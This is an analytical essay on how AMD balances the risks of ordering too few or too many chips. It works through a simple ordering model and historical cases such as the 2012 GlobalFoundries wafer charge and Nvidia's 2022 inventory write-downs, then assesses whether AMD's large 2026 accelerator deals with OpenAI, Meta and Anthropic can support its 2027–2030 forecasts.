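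If c_u is 50 and c_o is 20, the probability of covering demand is 50 ÷ 70, or about 71%. Suppose AMD expects demand of 100 units and its forecast errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. About two-thirds of outcomes then fall within one standard deviation of the forecast. The order that covers demand 71% of the time is 0.566 standard deviations above the forecast.

| | Standard deviation of 10 | Standard deviation of 40 |
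|---|---|---|
| Best order | 106 | 123 |
| Expected cost of error | 238 | 952 |
| Cost as a share of the profit from a perfect forecast | 5% | 19% |

The expected cost is (c_u + c_o) × the standard deviation × 0.340, where 0.340 is the height of the standard bell curve at 0.566. It therefore rises in proportion to the uncertainty. If AMD ignored the rule and ordered 100 units, the expected cost would be 279 in the first case and 1,117 in the second. The rule saves only about 15% of that, and AMD can avoid most of the remaining cost only by forecasting better or deciding later.

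Uncertainty raises the best order in this example because each missing unit costs more than each unused one. If each unused unit cost 100 instead of 20, the best order with a standard deviation of 40 would be 83, well below the forecast.

AMD's position is probably between the two. If unused products are worthless, c_o is what a product costs to make and c_u is its price minus that cost, so the rule's probability equals the gross margin. AMD (2026) reported a gross margin of 55% for the first quarter of 2026 on its May earnings call. With a standard deviation of 40, that gives an order of 105. On these assumptions AMD should order only slightly more than its forecast, though it could order more if it expected to find some use for the leftovers.

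The rule assumes a single decision, but AMD can commit to part of its supply now and part later.

It also treats c_o, the loss on an unused unit, as fixed. In practice that loss is small during a shortage and largest in a slump, when AMD is most likely to have spare capacity. Using an average c_o would therefore lead AMD to order too much.

Competition gives AMD a reason to reserve more capacity. Capacity that AMD turns down may go to Nvidia, and a customer that then fills a data centre with Nvidia's processors may write its software for them and buy the next generation too. Being one unit short can therefore cost AMD several times the profit on that unit.

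### Too few: the server CPU shortage of 2026

AMD's forecasts for the server CPU market changed more in nine months than the hypothetical 35% and 60% forecasts differ after five years.

| Date of forecast | Expected growth per year | Expected market in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About 18% | About $60 billion |
| May 2026 | More than 35% | More than $120 billion |
| August 2026 | More than 50% | About $220 billion |

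The August figures come from CRN's *AMD Q2 Earnings*, and AMD gave the earlier ones on its May call. Worked backwards from 2030, all three forecasts imply a 2025 market of $26 billion to $29 billion. AMD therefore barely changed its starting point, and nearly all of the increase came from a higher growth rate.

The CPU market in 2026 showed how quickly a wrong forecast can matter. First-year demand is 27% higher at 50% growth than at 18%, so a company that had ordered for 18% would have had about a fifth fewer chips than it needed.

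The extra demand came from inference (running trained AI models for users) and from AI agents. Agents send requests to other software, move data and keep track of many steps, and CPUs do much of that work. According to Focus Taiwan's *AMD CEO says rapid AI growth brings CPUs back into focus* (2026), Su said in May that CPU demand had been fairly flat in recent years while attention was on GPUs, and that nobody had regarded CPUs as scarce six to 12 months earlier. Lee and Blanchard quote her as saying demand was "significantly higher" than "any of us predicted a year ago".

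Planning further ahead gives suppliers time to build, but it would not necessarily have given AMD more wafer capacity in 2026. AMD would have needed to forecast that year's demand in about 2022 or 2023. A five-year plan written then would probably have assumed slow growth in CPU demand, because the AI agents behind the new demand barely existed.

The cost to AMD is hard to measure because companies don't record the sales they might have made. At a gross margin of 55%, each $100 million of CPUs it couldn't supply would have cost it $55 million in gross profit. Some customers will have waited, since other suppliers were short too. AMD's server CPU revenue rose by more than 50% in the first quarter, and the company reported gaining market share faster. As of May, the shortage seems to have limited AMD's growth without causing it to lose market share to competitors.

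That could change as competitors find more supply. On the same call, Joshua Buchalter, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, said AMD's x86 competitor (Intel) seemed to be improving its supply and CPUs based on Arm designs were gaining momentum.

### Too many: AMD's wafer contract with GlobalFoundries

AMD has already had a long wafer contract go wrong. In 2009, it split off its factories as GlobalFoundries, a foundry backed by an Abu Dhabi investment company. AMD agreed to buy nearly all its processors from GlobalFoundries until 2024, according to its annual report for 2012 (*Form 10-K*).

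At first AMD had too few wafers. GlobalFoundries had trouble with its 32-nanometre process in 2011, and too few of the chips worked, which hurt AMD's sales. In March 2012 the two companies changed the contract so that AMD had to buy a fixed number of wafers that year at fixed prices.

PC sales then weakened in the second half of 2012. The economy was poor, some buyers preferred tablets, and computer makers were reluctant to build up stock before the launch of Windows 8. AMD wrote down its inventory by $100 million in the third quarter, mostly for an older processor called Llano. On 6 December, nine months after agreeing to the fixed volume, AMD paid to get out of part of that commitment.

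AMD agreed to pay GlobalFoundries $320 million for wafers it no longer wanted, which AMD (2012) called a termination payment under a take-or-pay agreement. That was almost three times the $115 million or so it expected to spend on wafers in the fourth quarter of 2012. It also promised to buy about $1.15 billion of wafers in 2013 and $250 million in early 2014. GlobalFoundries let AMD spread the termination payment over a year, which helped because AMD was losing money.

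AMD's first estimate of the effect on its profits was too low. It announced a net charge of about $165 million, but its annual report shows $273 million. AMD had planned to add about $110 million of the fee to the value of its inventory, which would have delayed that cost until it sold the chips. The two figures differ by almost exactly that amount, so AMD probably concluded that the inventory wasn't worth the higher value.

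AMD recorded a much larger charge of $703 million earlier in 2012, but for a different mistake. It wanted another foundry to make some of its 28-nanometre chips, which its contract with GlobalFoundries didn't allow. For permission, AMD paid GlobalFoundries $425 million and gave up its remaining shares in the company, worth $278 million. AMD would have faced this charge even if its forecast of PC sales had been right, because it was tied to one supplier.

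In 2016, AMD became free to buy certain 14- and 7-nanometre chips from suppliers other than GlobalFoundries, according to its *Form 8-K* (2016), a notice to investors. In return, it paid $100 million and gave GlobalFoundries' owner the right to buy 75 million AMD shares at $5.98 each, a right then worth about $235 million. AMD also had to pay GlobalFoundries a further volume-based sum for certain wafers it bought from another foundry between 2017 and 2020.

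Those terms look good in hindsight. GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7-nanometre process in 2018, and TSMC made the 7-nanometre processors that brought AMD back into the server market. Still, the charges for the waived wafers and the two agreements on using other foundries came to about $1.3 billion, at a time when AMD's annual revenue was between $4 billion and $7 billion.

### Too many: Nvidia in 2022

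Nvidia ordered heavily during the chip shortage that followed the pandemic, and then demand fell. Nvidia's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) describes a supply chain that "swung from severe shortage to excess".

In the financial year that ended in January 2023, Nvidia recorded $2.17 billion of inventory charges, mostly for gaming and data centre products of its Ampere generation. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2023 Results* says the excess supply was largest relative to the demand the company had expected in China. Of the charges, $1.04 billion was for goods Nvidia already held, and $1.13 billion was for goods it had agreed to buy but no longer expected to need. A company has to recognise a loss on such an agreement when it expects one, even if it hasn't yet received or paid for the chips.

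Nvidia's gaming revenue fell by 27% over the year, partly because Nvidia sold less to its partners so that they could clear the stock they had built up. Nvidia also lost nearly all its sales of processors for mining cryptocurrency, which had brought in $550 million the year before.

Nvidia's total revenue was flat because data centre sales grew, but its gross margin fell from 64.9% to 56.9%. The charges account for almost exactly that drop.

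A shortage followed the surplus in 2023, when demand for Nvidia's data centre processors rose so quickly that CoWoS packaging became scarce. At the end of January 2023, just before the shortage, Nvidia had $5.16 billion of inventory and $3.45 billion of prepaid supply agreements. Some of that supply would have looked excessive in late 2022 and very useful a year later, although older gaming chips couldn't have met demand for new AI processors.

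### The right forecast and the wrong rules: AMD's MI308

In 2025 AMD lost money on chips that customers still wanted. It had designed the MI308, an accelerator for the Chinese market, to comply with earlier American export rules. In April the US government began to require a licence to export it, and AMD had no assurance of getting one. In its *Form 8-K* (2025), AMD warned of charges of up to about $800 million for inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves.

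AMD recorded a charge of about $800 million in the second quarter. It had expected the charge to reduce its gross margin for the quarter from about 54% to 43% (AMD, 2025), and it did. AMD's results for the quarter show record revenue of $7.7 billion but an operating loss of $134 million. Without the charge, AMD would have made an operating profit of about $670 million.

AMD reported that in the fourth quarter it sold about $390 million of MI308s to China and reversed about $360 million of the charge. That reduced the net cost for the year to about $440 million, a little over half the original charge.

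AMD couldn't have avoided this by studying its customers more closely, but it could have limited the loss by ordering less at a time or designing a product it could sell elsewhere. A year later, in May 2026, Su said China still provided about 20% of AMD's revenue, Lee and Blanchard report. A five-year supply contract gives governments more time to change the rules before AMD has sold the chips.

The charges in the three cases of unwanted supply were large but affordable:

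| Case | Charge | Revenue that year | Charge as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD, GlobalFoundries wafers, 2012 | $273 million | $5.4 billion | 5.0% |
| Nvidia, Ampere products, fiscal 2023 | $2.17 billion | $27.0 billion | 8.0% |
| AMD, MI308, 2025 | $440 million, net | $34.6 billion | 1.3% |

AMD has more to lose from a wrong forecast now than it did then. By June 2026 it had committed $30.3 billion. If a tenth of that turned out to be unneeded, and AMD couldn't cancel or resell any of the excess, it would lose about $3 billion.

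### Order inflation

Forecasts become less reliable during a shortage, partly because buyers who expect to get only part of what they order have a reason to ask for more than they need. This is called order inflation.

Suppose a supplier can make 100 units, and two customers need 80 each. If the supplier splits them in proportion to orders, each customer gets 50. If one customer orders 160 instead, it gets about 67 and the other gets about 33. The second customer soon learns to order 160 as well. Each then gets 50 again, but the supplier has orders for 320 units when its customers need only 160.

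If the supplier expands to 200 units, each customer takes the 80 it needs and cancels the rest. The supplier is then left with 40 units of idle capacity, even though it built much less than its orders seemed to justify. Buyers can also inflate demand by placing the same order with two suppliers and cancelling the slower one.

C. C. Wei described how forecasts can overlap even when customers are honest. TSMC can correct for this overlap by comparing the forecasts with the size of the market. Exaggeration is harder to correct for because it grows as the shortage worsens and disappears when the shortage ends.

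Customers who can cancel orders for free have little to lose by overstating how many chips they need. AMD's customers could generally cancel more than 30 days before shipment without significant fees, according to the company's *Form 10-K* for 2012. AMD had to commit to its wafers much earlier, so it bore most of the risk.

It is hard to tell how much order inflation there was in 2026. AMD based its higher CPU forecast in May partly on longer-term forecasts from customers, who had good reason to ask for more than they needed while supply was tight. It also made its own estimate of how much computing AI agents would need, which gave it some protection against exaggeration. Sales did grow, but a customer worried about supply may buy chips early and store them. On the May call, AMD also said that the largest customers' forecasts for its MI450 series of accelerators, which includes the MI455X,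 had risen above its initial plans. That could reflect strong demand, order inflation or both.

Prepayments and binding contracts should reduce exaggeration, because they make buyers pay for what they order. Suppose the customer that needs 80 units orders 160, and again loses 50 on each unit it is short and 20 on each unit it can't use. If supply stays scarce and the other customer is honest, exaggerating gets it 17 more units, worth about 830. If supply is plentiful, it must take 80 units it can't use, which costs it 1,600. Exaggerating is worthwhile only if the buyer thinks the chance of plentiful supply is below about a third.

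A smaller deposit is a weaker deterrent. If the customer could abandon each unwanted unit for 5 instead of 20, the loss would be only 400, and exaggerating would be worthwhile up to a chance of about two-thirds. With free cancellation, it would always be worthwhile. The strict terms of the new memory contracts should therefore discourage exaggeration more than the old 12-month agreements did, though a buyer who is sure the shortage will last may still ask for too much.

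Contracts do much less to prevent honest mistakes. Nvidia had billions of dollars of prepayments and purchase obligations in 2022 and still ordered too much. AMD agreed to its fixed number of GlobalFoundries wafers soon after a year of shortages, when it presumably believed it would need them. A binding contract may even make the supplier less careful, because the buyer will pay for much of any unneeded capacity.

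### How to limit the damage

AMD can reduce the cost of a wrong forecast by committing in stages. In the earlier example, expected demand is 100 units with a standard deviation of 40, and ordering everything now has an expected error cost of 952. If AMD will know enough in two years to reduce the standard deviation to 10, it can order 80 units now and decide on the rest then, which lowers the expected cost to about 330.

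In about one case in four, AMD's later forecast would call for fewer than 80 units, and it would still have too many. In the other cases it would order the extra units it needed. The later order would average about 32 units across all cases. AMD could pay roughly 20 extra for each of those units, or two-fifths of its profit on each, before it did as badly as by ordering everything at once, which gives a rough idea of what a reservation could be worth to AMD. The supplier also has to be willing to hold the capacity open, which is difficult when other customers would sign for it immediately.

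AMD's 2016 agreement with GlobalFoundries set purchase targets for each year from 2016 to 2020, but AMD had to pay only part of any shortfall, and the companies agreed on prices a year at a time. This gave AMD much more room for error than the fixed volume it accepted in 2012.

Capacity that several products can share also lowers the cost of a wrong forecast. Suppose AMD has two products, each with expected demand of 100 and a standard deviation of 40. If each needs its own capacity, the total expected cost of error is 1,904. If they can share capacity and their forecast errors are independent, a surplus of one will sometimes offset a shortage of the other, and the cost falls by 29% to about 1,350. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.5, the cost falls by only 13%.

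AMD's processor designs make it easier to share chips between products. Su said in May, according to Lee and Blanchard, that one of AMD's two big bets had been to break processors into smaller pieces and join them with advanced packaging. In several generations, AMD has used the same small processor chip in desktop PCs and servers. It can therefore start the wafers and wait until packaging to decide which product the chips will go into.

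That flexibility would have been useful in 2026, when server demand was rising and PC demand was weakening. AMD said in May that it was planning for lower PC shipments in the second half of the year because memory and other parts had become more expensive. TechRadar's *AMD was a lot of people's last hope* reports that Su has also predicted a double-digit percentage fall in PC sales in 2027. AMD can use some of the wafers it no longer needs for PCs to make server CPUs, as long as the PC and server chips use the same process and AMD can get the right packaging.

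Sharing supply works less well between accelerators and server CPUs. Both can use the same 2-nanometre capacity, but AMD has no use for spare HBM in a CPU. AI also drives demand for both, so a fall in AI spending would probably leave AMD with too many of each.

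## The demand AMD expects, and the orders behind it

AMD expects its revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027, and Lisa Su says the company knows which data centres the accelerators will go into. It has much less evidence of demand for 2029 and 2030. Its largest customers have agreements that could run that long, but only the first part of each has a public start date. For the rest, AMD relies mainly on a forecast of the whole market.

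### A year of rising forecasts

AMD set its targets for the next three to five years at an investor meeting in November 2025. AMD (2025) expected the whole company to grow by more than 35% a year, its data centre business by more than 60%, and the part of that business that sells AI accelerators by more than 80%. It also forecast that the whole data centre market, including other companies' sales, would reach about $1 trillion in 2030. AMD has raised its outlook four times since then.

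| Date | AMD's own growth | Market in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Over 35% a year; data centre over 60% | Data centre: about $1 trillion |
| May 2026 | Expects to exceed its targets | Server CPUs: over $120 billion |
| July 2026 | – | Accelerators: about $1.4 trillion; server CPUs: about $220 billion; all computing: about $2 trillion |
| August 2026 | Data centre revenue to more than double in 2027; company to grow faster than 40% a year | As in July |
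| November 2026 | Company revenue up more than 80% in 2027, with server CPU revenue doubling | Server CPUs: still about $220 billion |

AMD raised its data centre forecast by about 60% in eight months, from about $1 trillion to about $1.6 trillion. The new figure is the total for accelerators and server CPUs on AMD's slides from its July product event. *AAI 2026* (2026), a press release from the event, gives $2 trillion, but that also counts chips for PCs and other devices, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier forecast.

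The August figures come from Dolphin Research's *AMD (Trans)* (2026), a paraphrased transcript of AMD's results call. The November figures come from Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the next call.

AMD's data centre business brought in about $16.6 billion in 2025, nearly half of the company's $34.6 billion in revenue. The table shows what the growth rates would mean in dollars.

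| $ billion | 2025 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company at 35% a year | 34.6 | 63 | 85 | 155 |
| Data centre at 60% a year | 16.6 | 42 | 68 | 174 |
| Company, November 2026 forecast | – | At least 94 | – | – |
| Data centre, November 2026 forecast | – | At least 75 | – | – |

AMD's growth targets are minimums, and its target of 35% a year for the whole company was cautious from the start, because the targets for its parts imply faster growth. If the data centre business grows 60% a year and everything else grows 10%, which was AMD's target for its other businesses, the company grows about 39% a year over three years and 42% over five. If the data centre business grew 60% a year and the whole company only 35%, the data centre business would be larger than the company by 2030.

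The November 2026 forecast is far above either path. AMD's revenue was $35.2 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, and it expects about $17 billion in the fourth, so revenue for the year should be about $52 billion. Growth of 80% would bring 2027 revenue to $94 billion, which is 50% more than the original target implied for that year and more than it implied for 2028. AMD also expects data centres to provide more than 80% of its 2027 revenue, or at least $75 billion.

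AMD's expectations for the years after 2027 are less clear. In August an analyst asked whether AMD planned to grow faster than the market, which it expected to grow by about 40% a year until 2030, and AMD said it did. If AMD meant average growth from 2025, its revenue would be above $186 billion in 2030. Once it had reached $94 billion in 2027, it would need to grow only about 26% a year to get there. If AMD also meant more than 40% in every year after 2027, revenue would be above $258 billion in 2030. The second figure is almost 40% higher, a large difference for anyone deciding in 2026 how many wafers AMD will want in 2030.

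### What the customers have agreed to

Three AI developers account for most of the business AMD has announced. Their agreements total 14 gigawatts, according to *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (Burke, 2026).

| Customer | Announced | Size | First deliveries | Later deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 6 GW | First gigawatt from the second half of 2026 | Several generations of accelerator |
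| Oracle | October 2025 | 50,000 accelerators at first | Second half of 2026 | 2027 onwards |
| Meta | February 2026 | Up to 6 GW | First gigawatt from the second half of 2026 | Several generations of accelerator |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Up to 2 GW | First gigawatt from the first half of 2027 | Same generation, so probably by 2028 |
| Microsoft | By July 2026 | No figure | Helios racks running by November 2026 | – |

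The gigawatt figures are best read as ceilings, because they are given as "up to" amounts. AMD (2026) called the Meta deal a "definitive" agreement, which means a signed contract rather than a statement of intent like its memorandum with Samsung. But a binding contract can still let the customer decide how much to buy. Even the OpenAI figure, which AMD announced as a plain six gigawatts, appears as "up to" six in Burke's total.

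The agreements may also overlap. AMD said in August that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta would use its accelerators through several cloud companies as well as in their own data centres. Microsoft plans to offer Helios to its AI customers, and Oracle rents computing power to AI developers. A rack that Oracle buys and rents to OpenAI could count towards both companies' plans, so adding Oracle's and Microsoft's purchases to the 14 gigawatts could count some hardware twice.

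The dollar value depends on the price of a gigawatt. When it announced the Meta deal, AMD (2026) told investors to expect "significant double digit billions of dollars per gigawatt". In August an analyst suggested at least $15 billion, and AMD said that was roughly right. At that price, 14 gigawatts would bring in $210 billion, four times AMD's expected revenue for 2026. According to VectorShift's summary of a November 2025 call, AMD said the OpenAI deal alone could bring in well over $100 billion. That works out to at least about $17 billion per gigawatt.

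All three developers have other suppliers. OpenAI is preparing its own accelerators, and Nvidia has discussed investing $30 billion in it, according to The Star's *AMD to sell Anthropic tens of billions in AI servers* (2026). On the November 2025 call, Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, asked how much AMD could rely on OpenAI, which was signing with several suppliers while power and money were limited. A customer that has agreed to buy more hardware than it can power will have to let down at least one supplier. This resembles order inflation but is milder, because the customer may well intend to buy everything when it signs.

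### How AMD rewards customers for buying

OpenAI and Meta each received a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a set price, for up to 160 million AMD shares. Under the OpenAI warrant, as AMD described it to the American regulator in October 2025, the price is one cent a share. OpenAI earns the shares in batches as it moves from its first gigawatt to its sixth, but AMD's share price must also reach a set level for each batch, rising to $600 for the last. The warrant expires in October 2030, which is the closest thing the deal has to a public end date.

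The warrant works like a rebate paid in shares. Suppose OpenAI buys all six gigawatts at $15 billion each, or $90 billion. If it earned all 160 million shares and could sell them at $600, it would receive $96 billion, more than it paid for the hardware. It would probably receive less, because it would earn the earlier batches at lower share prices and might sell them sooner, but the proceeds could still cover a large part of the purchase.

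In exchange, AMD gives up part of the company. It had about 1.66 billion shares in mid-2026, so each warrant could add almost 10% to the total, and the two together almost 20%. AMD counts the cost in its official profit but not in the adjusted profit that it emphasises. Eastmoney's summary of the November results mentions a large non-cash adjustment for customers' warrants.

It is likely that OpenAI and Meta are largely free to decide whether to buy the later gigawatts, and that AMD is giving them warrants to encourage them to buy. If they were already obliged to take all 12 gigawatts, AMD would have little reason to reward them for each further step.

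That incentive would weaken if spending on AI fell, because AMD's shares would probably fall too. The price targets would be harder to reach and the shares customers had not yet earned would be worth less, so customers would have less reason to keep buying just as they were looking for savings.

AMD committed instead to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic as the reward under their agreement (AMD, 2026). The Star reports that the investment depends on Anthropic reaching certain stages of deployment. Two gigawatts would cost Anthropic about $30 billion at the same price, so AMD could return up to a sixth of that revenue as investment. In exchange, AMD would own shares that could end up worth more or less than it paid.

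This is very probably the $5 billion of investments in AMD's June accounts whose recipient AMD didn't name, because the amount and timing match. If so, none of that money will go into new factories, and the known investment in AMD's supply chain is the $10 billion for Taiwan. AMD expected in those accounts to make the investments by the end of its 2028 financial year, so it presumably expects Anthropic to have reached most of its deployment stages by then.

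### How much of each year the agreements cover

The three developers' first gigawatts total three. An analyst on AMD's November 2026 call asked about the roughly three gigawatts that AMD was due to deploy in 2027. Some of that hardware will ship in late 2026.

A rough calculation suggests that AMD can meet its 2027 forecast with few accelerator sales beyond the first gigawatts from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. AMD doesn't publish separate revenue for server CPUs and accelerators, but it expects data centre revenue in 2026 to be more than double the 2025 figure, or at least $33 billion. If server CPUs provide between half and two-thirds of that and then double as AMD expects, they will bring in $33 billion to $44 billion in 2027. That leaves about $31 billion to $42 billion of the forecast $75 billion for accelerators, which is between two and three gigawatts at $15 billion per gigawatt.

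The forecast also depends on each of them. If one gigawatt slipped from 2027 into 2028, AMD would lose $15 billion of revenue in 2027 and grow about 51% instead of 80%. It would still have paid for many of the parts.

After 2027, at most 11 gigawatts remain under the three agreements. Suppose customers take all of it by the end of 2030, and AMD wants its accelerator business to grow 40% a year from three gigawatts in 2027.

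| | Gigawatts needed |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 4.2 |
| 2029 | 5.9 |
| 2030 | 8.2 |
| Total | 18.3 |

The 11 gigawatts would cover about 60% of the total. AMD would have to win the other seven gigawatts from new customers or from larger deals with these three, unless later hardware brought in about two-thirds more revenue per gigawatt. Higher prices are plausible, since AMD plans a more powerful rack every year, but an increase of two-thirds would be large.

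Nobody has published a timetable for those 11 gigawatts, and AMD has yet to design much of the hardware. Its July slides show accelerators only as far as the MI600, which is due in 2028 and marked as still in development. Its server CPU plans reach 2030. A customer asking in 2026 for a gigawatt of AMD accelerators in 2030 is choosing AMD as a supplier before there is a specific product to choose.

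More deals are likely. Su said in November that AMD was working with several AI developers on multi-gigawatt deployments of the MI500, its 2027 accelerator. AMD also sells to many customers who want Helios in smaller quantities. European governments have ordered a related accelerator for the LUMI-AI supercomputer, due in the second half of 2027. Such orders spread the risk, but it takes a great many to replace those of one large developer.

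### How far ahead AMD can see

AMD describes its knowledge of customers' plans as "visibility", which covers more than their orders. Before a Helios rack can run, the customer needs land, a building, a power connection, cooling and funding, and AMD can check on most of these while the data centre is being built.

AMD has made four statements about visibility on its results calls, and they show how far it reaches:

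- In November 2025, Su said AMD and OpenAI were planning "multiple quarters out" to make sure of power and supply, according to Constellation Research's *AMD's data center, PC units shine in Q3*.
- In May 2026, AMD said it knew which data centres would receive the accelerators it was due to deliver in 2027.
- In August, it said it had good visibility into the HBM it needed for 2027 deliveries and saw nothing in customers' construction plans to make it doubt its targets.
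- In November 2026, Su again said AMD knew the locations for 2027, as Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, reports.

In May, the end of 2027 was about 20 months away. By November it was 14 months away, and Su was still talking about 2027. AMD may know more about 2028 than it has said, but on the public evidence its view of customers' data centres still doesn't extend past 2027, although it now plans supply further ahead.

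Su reportedly gave similar figures in July. She said AMD could see 12 to 18 months into customers' power plans and was planning capacity for growth in 2027 and 2028, while 2029 and 2030 would depend on how fast the wider industry could build. AMD's recorded statements fit that account well.

TSMC needs three to five years to bring a new factory to full output, but AMD can check its customers' plans for about a year and a half ahead at best. So AMD has to give its suppliers its requirements one and a half to four years before it can confirm that a customer has somewhere to put the chips. Until then, it relies partly on customers' own forecasts and has to use its own market forecast for the rest.

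This would be true of almost any company that sells to data centres. An empty site can become a working data centre in about two years if power is available, so a customer has no reason to decide in 2026 exactly where its 2030 hardware will go. The gap gives AMD a reason to share forecasts for the later years without committing to fixed volumes.

### Whether the customers can pay

AMD's forecast for 2030 requires a large increase in spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest a combined total of up to about $740 billion in 2026, based on figures Fortune published in October. That money has to pay for buildings, power equipment and networks as well as chips. AMD expects the world to spend nearly twice as much, about $1.4 trillion, on accelerators alone in 2030.

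If accelerators made up half the cost of a data centre (an illustrative share), the world would have to invest $2.8 trillion in AI data centres in 2030. Reaching that from $740 billion would take growth of about 39% a year for four years. The four companies increased their spending by about 80% in 2026, so growth could slow considerably and still meet AMD's forecast. But the same percentage growth requires more money each year, and the companies have less spare cash to pay for it. The Next Web reported in October that the building boom had already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more than their businesses brought in.

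By Bloomberg's count, the same four companies and Oracle had also committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending by late October, covering data centres, equipment, energy and leases, along with some unrelated items. This is good for AMD because a company that has signed a long lease on a data centre will want processors to fill it, though the commitments don't oblige it to choose AMD's. The leases can also run for up to 30 years, long enough to outlast many generations of accelerator, so a company under pressure could keep the building and delay replacing the chips.

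Borrowing covers more and more of the cost. Reuters reported in late November that the Bank of England saw AI debt as a growing risk to the financial system, with the largest cloud companies on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It was concerned about lenders and markets, not chip suppliers, but if lenders raised interest rates or stopped lending, AMD would be affected quickly because customers could delay the gigawatts they had not yet committed to.

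AMD's own deals are "circular" in that AMD helps to pay for some of the demand it reports. It invests in Anthropic, which buys its accelerators, and it gives OpenAI and Meta shares through warrants as they buy. Its rent guarantees also make it easier for other companies to open the data centres that will hold accelerators. The proportion AMD helps to pay for is modest for Anthropic, at up to a sixth of its purchases, and harder to judge for the warrants because it depends on AMD's share price.

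The customers vary widely in financial strength. Meta has a large and profitable advertising business. Anthropic is growing fast but has committed to spend far more than it earns. According to Fortune's report on Anthropic's November filing, the company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12 times as much as a year earlier, and it made an operating loss of $567 million. It had about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing, equal to about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

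Anthropic will pay those commitments over many years, so it can meet them without another twelvefold increase in revenue. If revenue doubled twice more, the commitments would equal a little over three years of revenue. The two gigawatts from AMD would cost about 3% of the $895 billion, so Anthropic could easily afford them if its business did well. In a slump, AMD would be one of many suppliers asking for money, and the second gigawatt would be an obvious purchase to postpone.

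On the November call, an analyst asked Su whether customers would have the financing and the land for 2027. According to Kovar's report, Su discussed land, power and buildings and said AMD had planned the increase jointly with its customers, but she did not say how they would pay. AMD's detailed knowledge of data centres is still indirect evidence that customers can pay, because few companies finish a data centre without having arranged to fill it. This evidence is much stronger for 2027 than for later years.

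### Whether they can power the racks

For 2027, data centre construction may limit AMD's accelerator sales more than chip supply does. AMD said in August that it had enough supply to exceed its forecast, and that any extra sales would depend on customers' construction plans. For server CPUs, supply was the limit. By November, AMD was saying that demand exceeded supply.

Local opposition is making new data centres harder to build in the United States. On 3 November, the day AMD reported its third-quarter results, people in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Opponents were worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

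The votes are unlikely to change AMD's 2027 forecast much, because data centres that will receive racks in 2027 must already have their sites and permits, and most are well into construction. They matter more for 2029 and 2030, when customers will be using sites they haven't chosen yet. Developers can move to other towns or countries, and 41 local measures cover a very small part of the United States. But each move takes time, and the places with spare power are limited.

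A delay of this kind would be awkward for AMD even if demand stayed strong. The customer would still want the accelerators, but later, and by then it might prefer a newer generation. Meanwhile, AMD would hold the processors and HBM it had bought on the original schedule.

### What the latest results add

Chip shares had fallen by about a third in August. JRJ reports that before AMD's November results, investors were worried about returns on AI investment, whether the big technology companies could keep spending, and the high prices of chip shares. AMD's second-quarter cash flow had added to their unease. Free cash flow was $1.6 billion, about 5% below analysts' expectations, and AMD spent $808 million on property and equipment when analysts had expected $309 million, according to S&P Global (2026).

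A fall in share prices is weak evidence about orders. Investors can value a company less because interest rates have risen or because they had been too optimistic, and AMD's customers didn't publicly cancel any orders in August. The fall matters to AMD mainly because its share price affects the value of the warrants, and because AI developers raise money from the same investors.

AMD's third-quarter revenue rose 45% from a year earlier to $13.4 billion, and its data centre revenue almost doubled to $8.5 billion (Blackwood, 2026, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*). Its fourth-quarter forecast of $17 billion was well above the $16.2 billion that analysts expected, and its shares rose about 8% in late trading (Park, 2026, *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"*).

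Su said that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had all brought their first Helios racks online and were running their latest models on them. Park, citing Reuters, describes Meta as testing early systems, so "online" may mean anything from a trial to full use. AMD made the first deliveries on the schedule it had given a year earlier, which removes one of the larger risks to the 2027 forecast.

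AMD was also putting more of its own money into inventory based on that forecast. Inventory rose 35%, from $8.5 billion in June to $11.5 billion in September, in line with the sales AMD expects. In June, AMD held about 1.4 times what it would need for the next quarter's sales, compared with about 1.5 times in September if next-quarter revenue reaches $17 billion. If revenue falls short, the ratio will be higher, and the increase in inventory could be a warning sign.

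TSMC reached the same view of demand after its own checks on cloud companies and their building sites. But TSMC also profits from the boom, and it relies on much of the same evidence as AMD. Both companies ask the same few cloud companies and AI developers what they intend to buy, so if those customers misjudge their needs, AMD and TSMC will misjudge demand too.

The best independent evidence for the demand AMD expects is that people are paying for AI. Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who use its models, and so does much of the growth at OpenAI. In October, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts and found that the two companies' combined annualised revenue had reached $100 billion by July. Experienced forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Speaking about personal AI agents in November, Su noted that more than 10 million people had activated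 Meta's Muse in its first six weeks, though this is evidence of interest more than of revenue.

AMD's short-term forecasts have been reliable, if slightly low. Revenue was about 3% above the midpoint of its forecast range in both the second and third quarters of 2026. In August AMD expected server CPU revenue to grow by more than 80% in the second half of the year, and in the third quarter that revenue more than doubled. Its long-term forecasts have changed much more, with the one for server CPUs changing the most.
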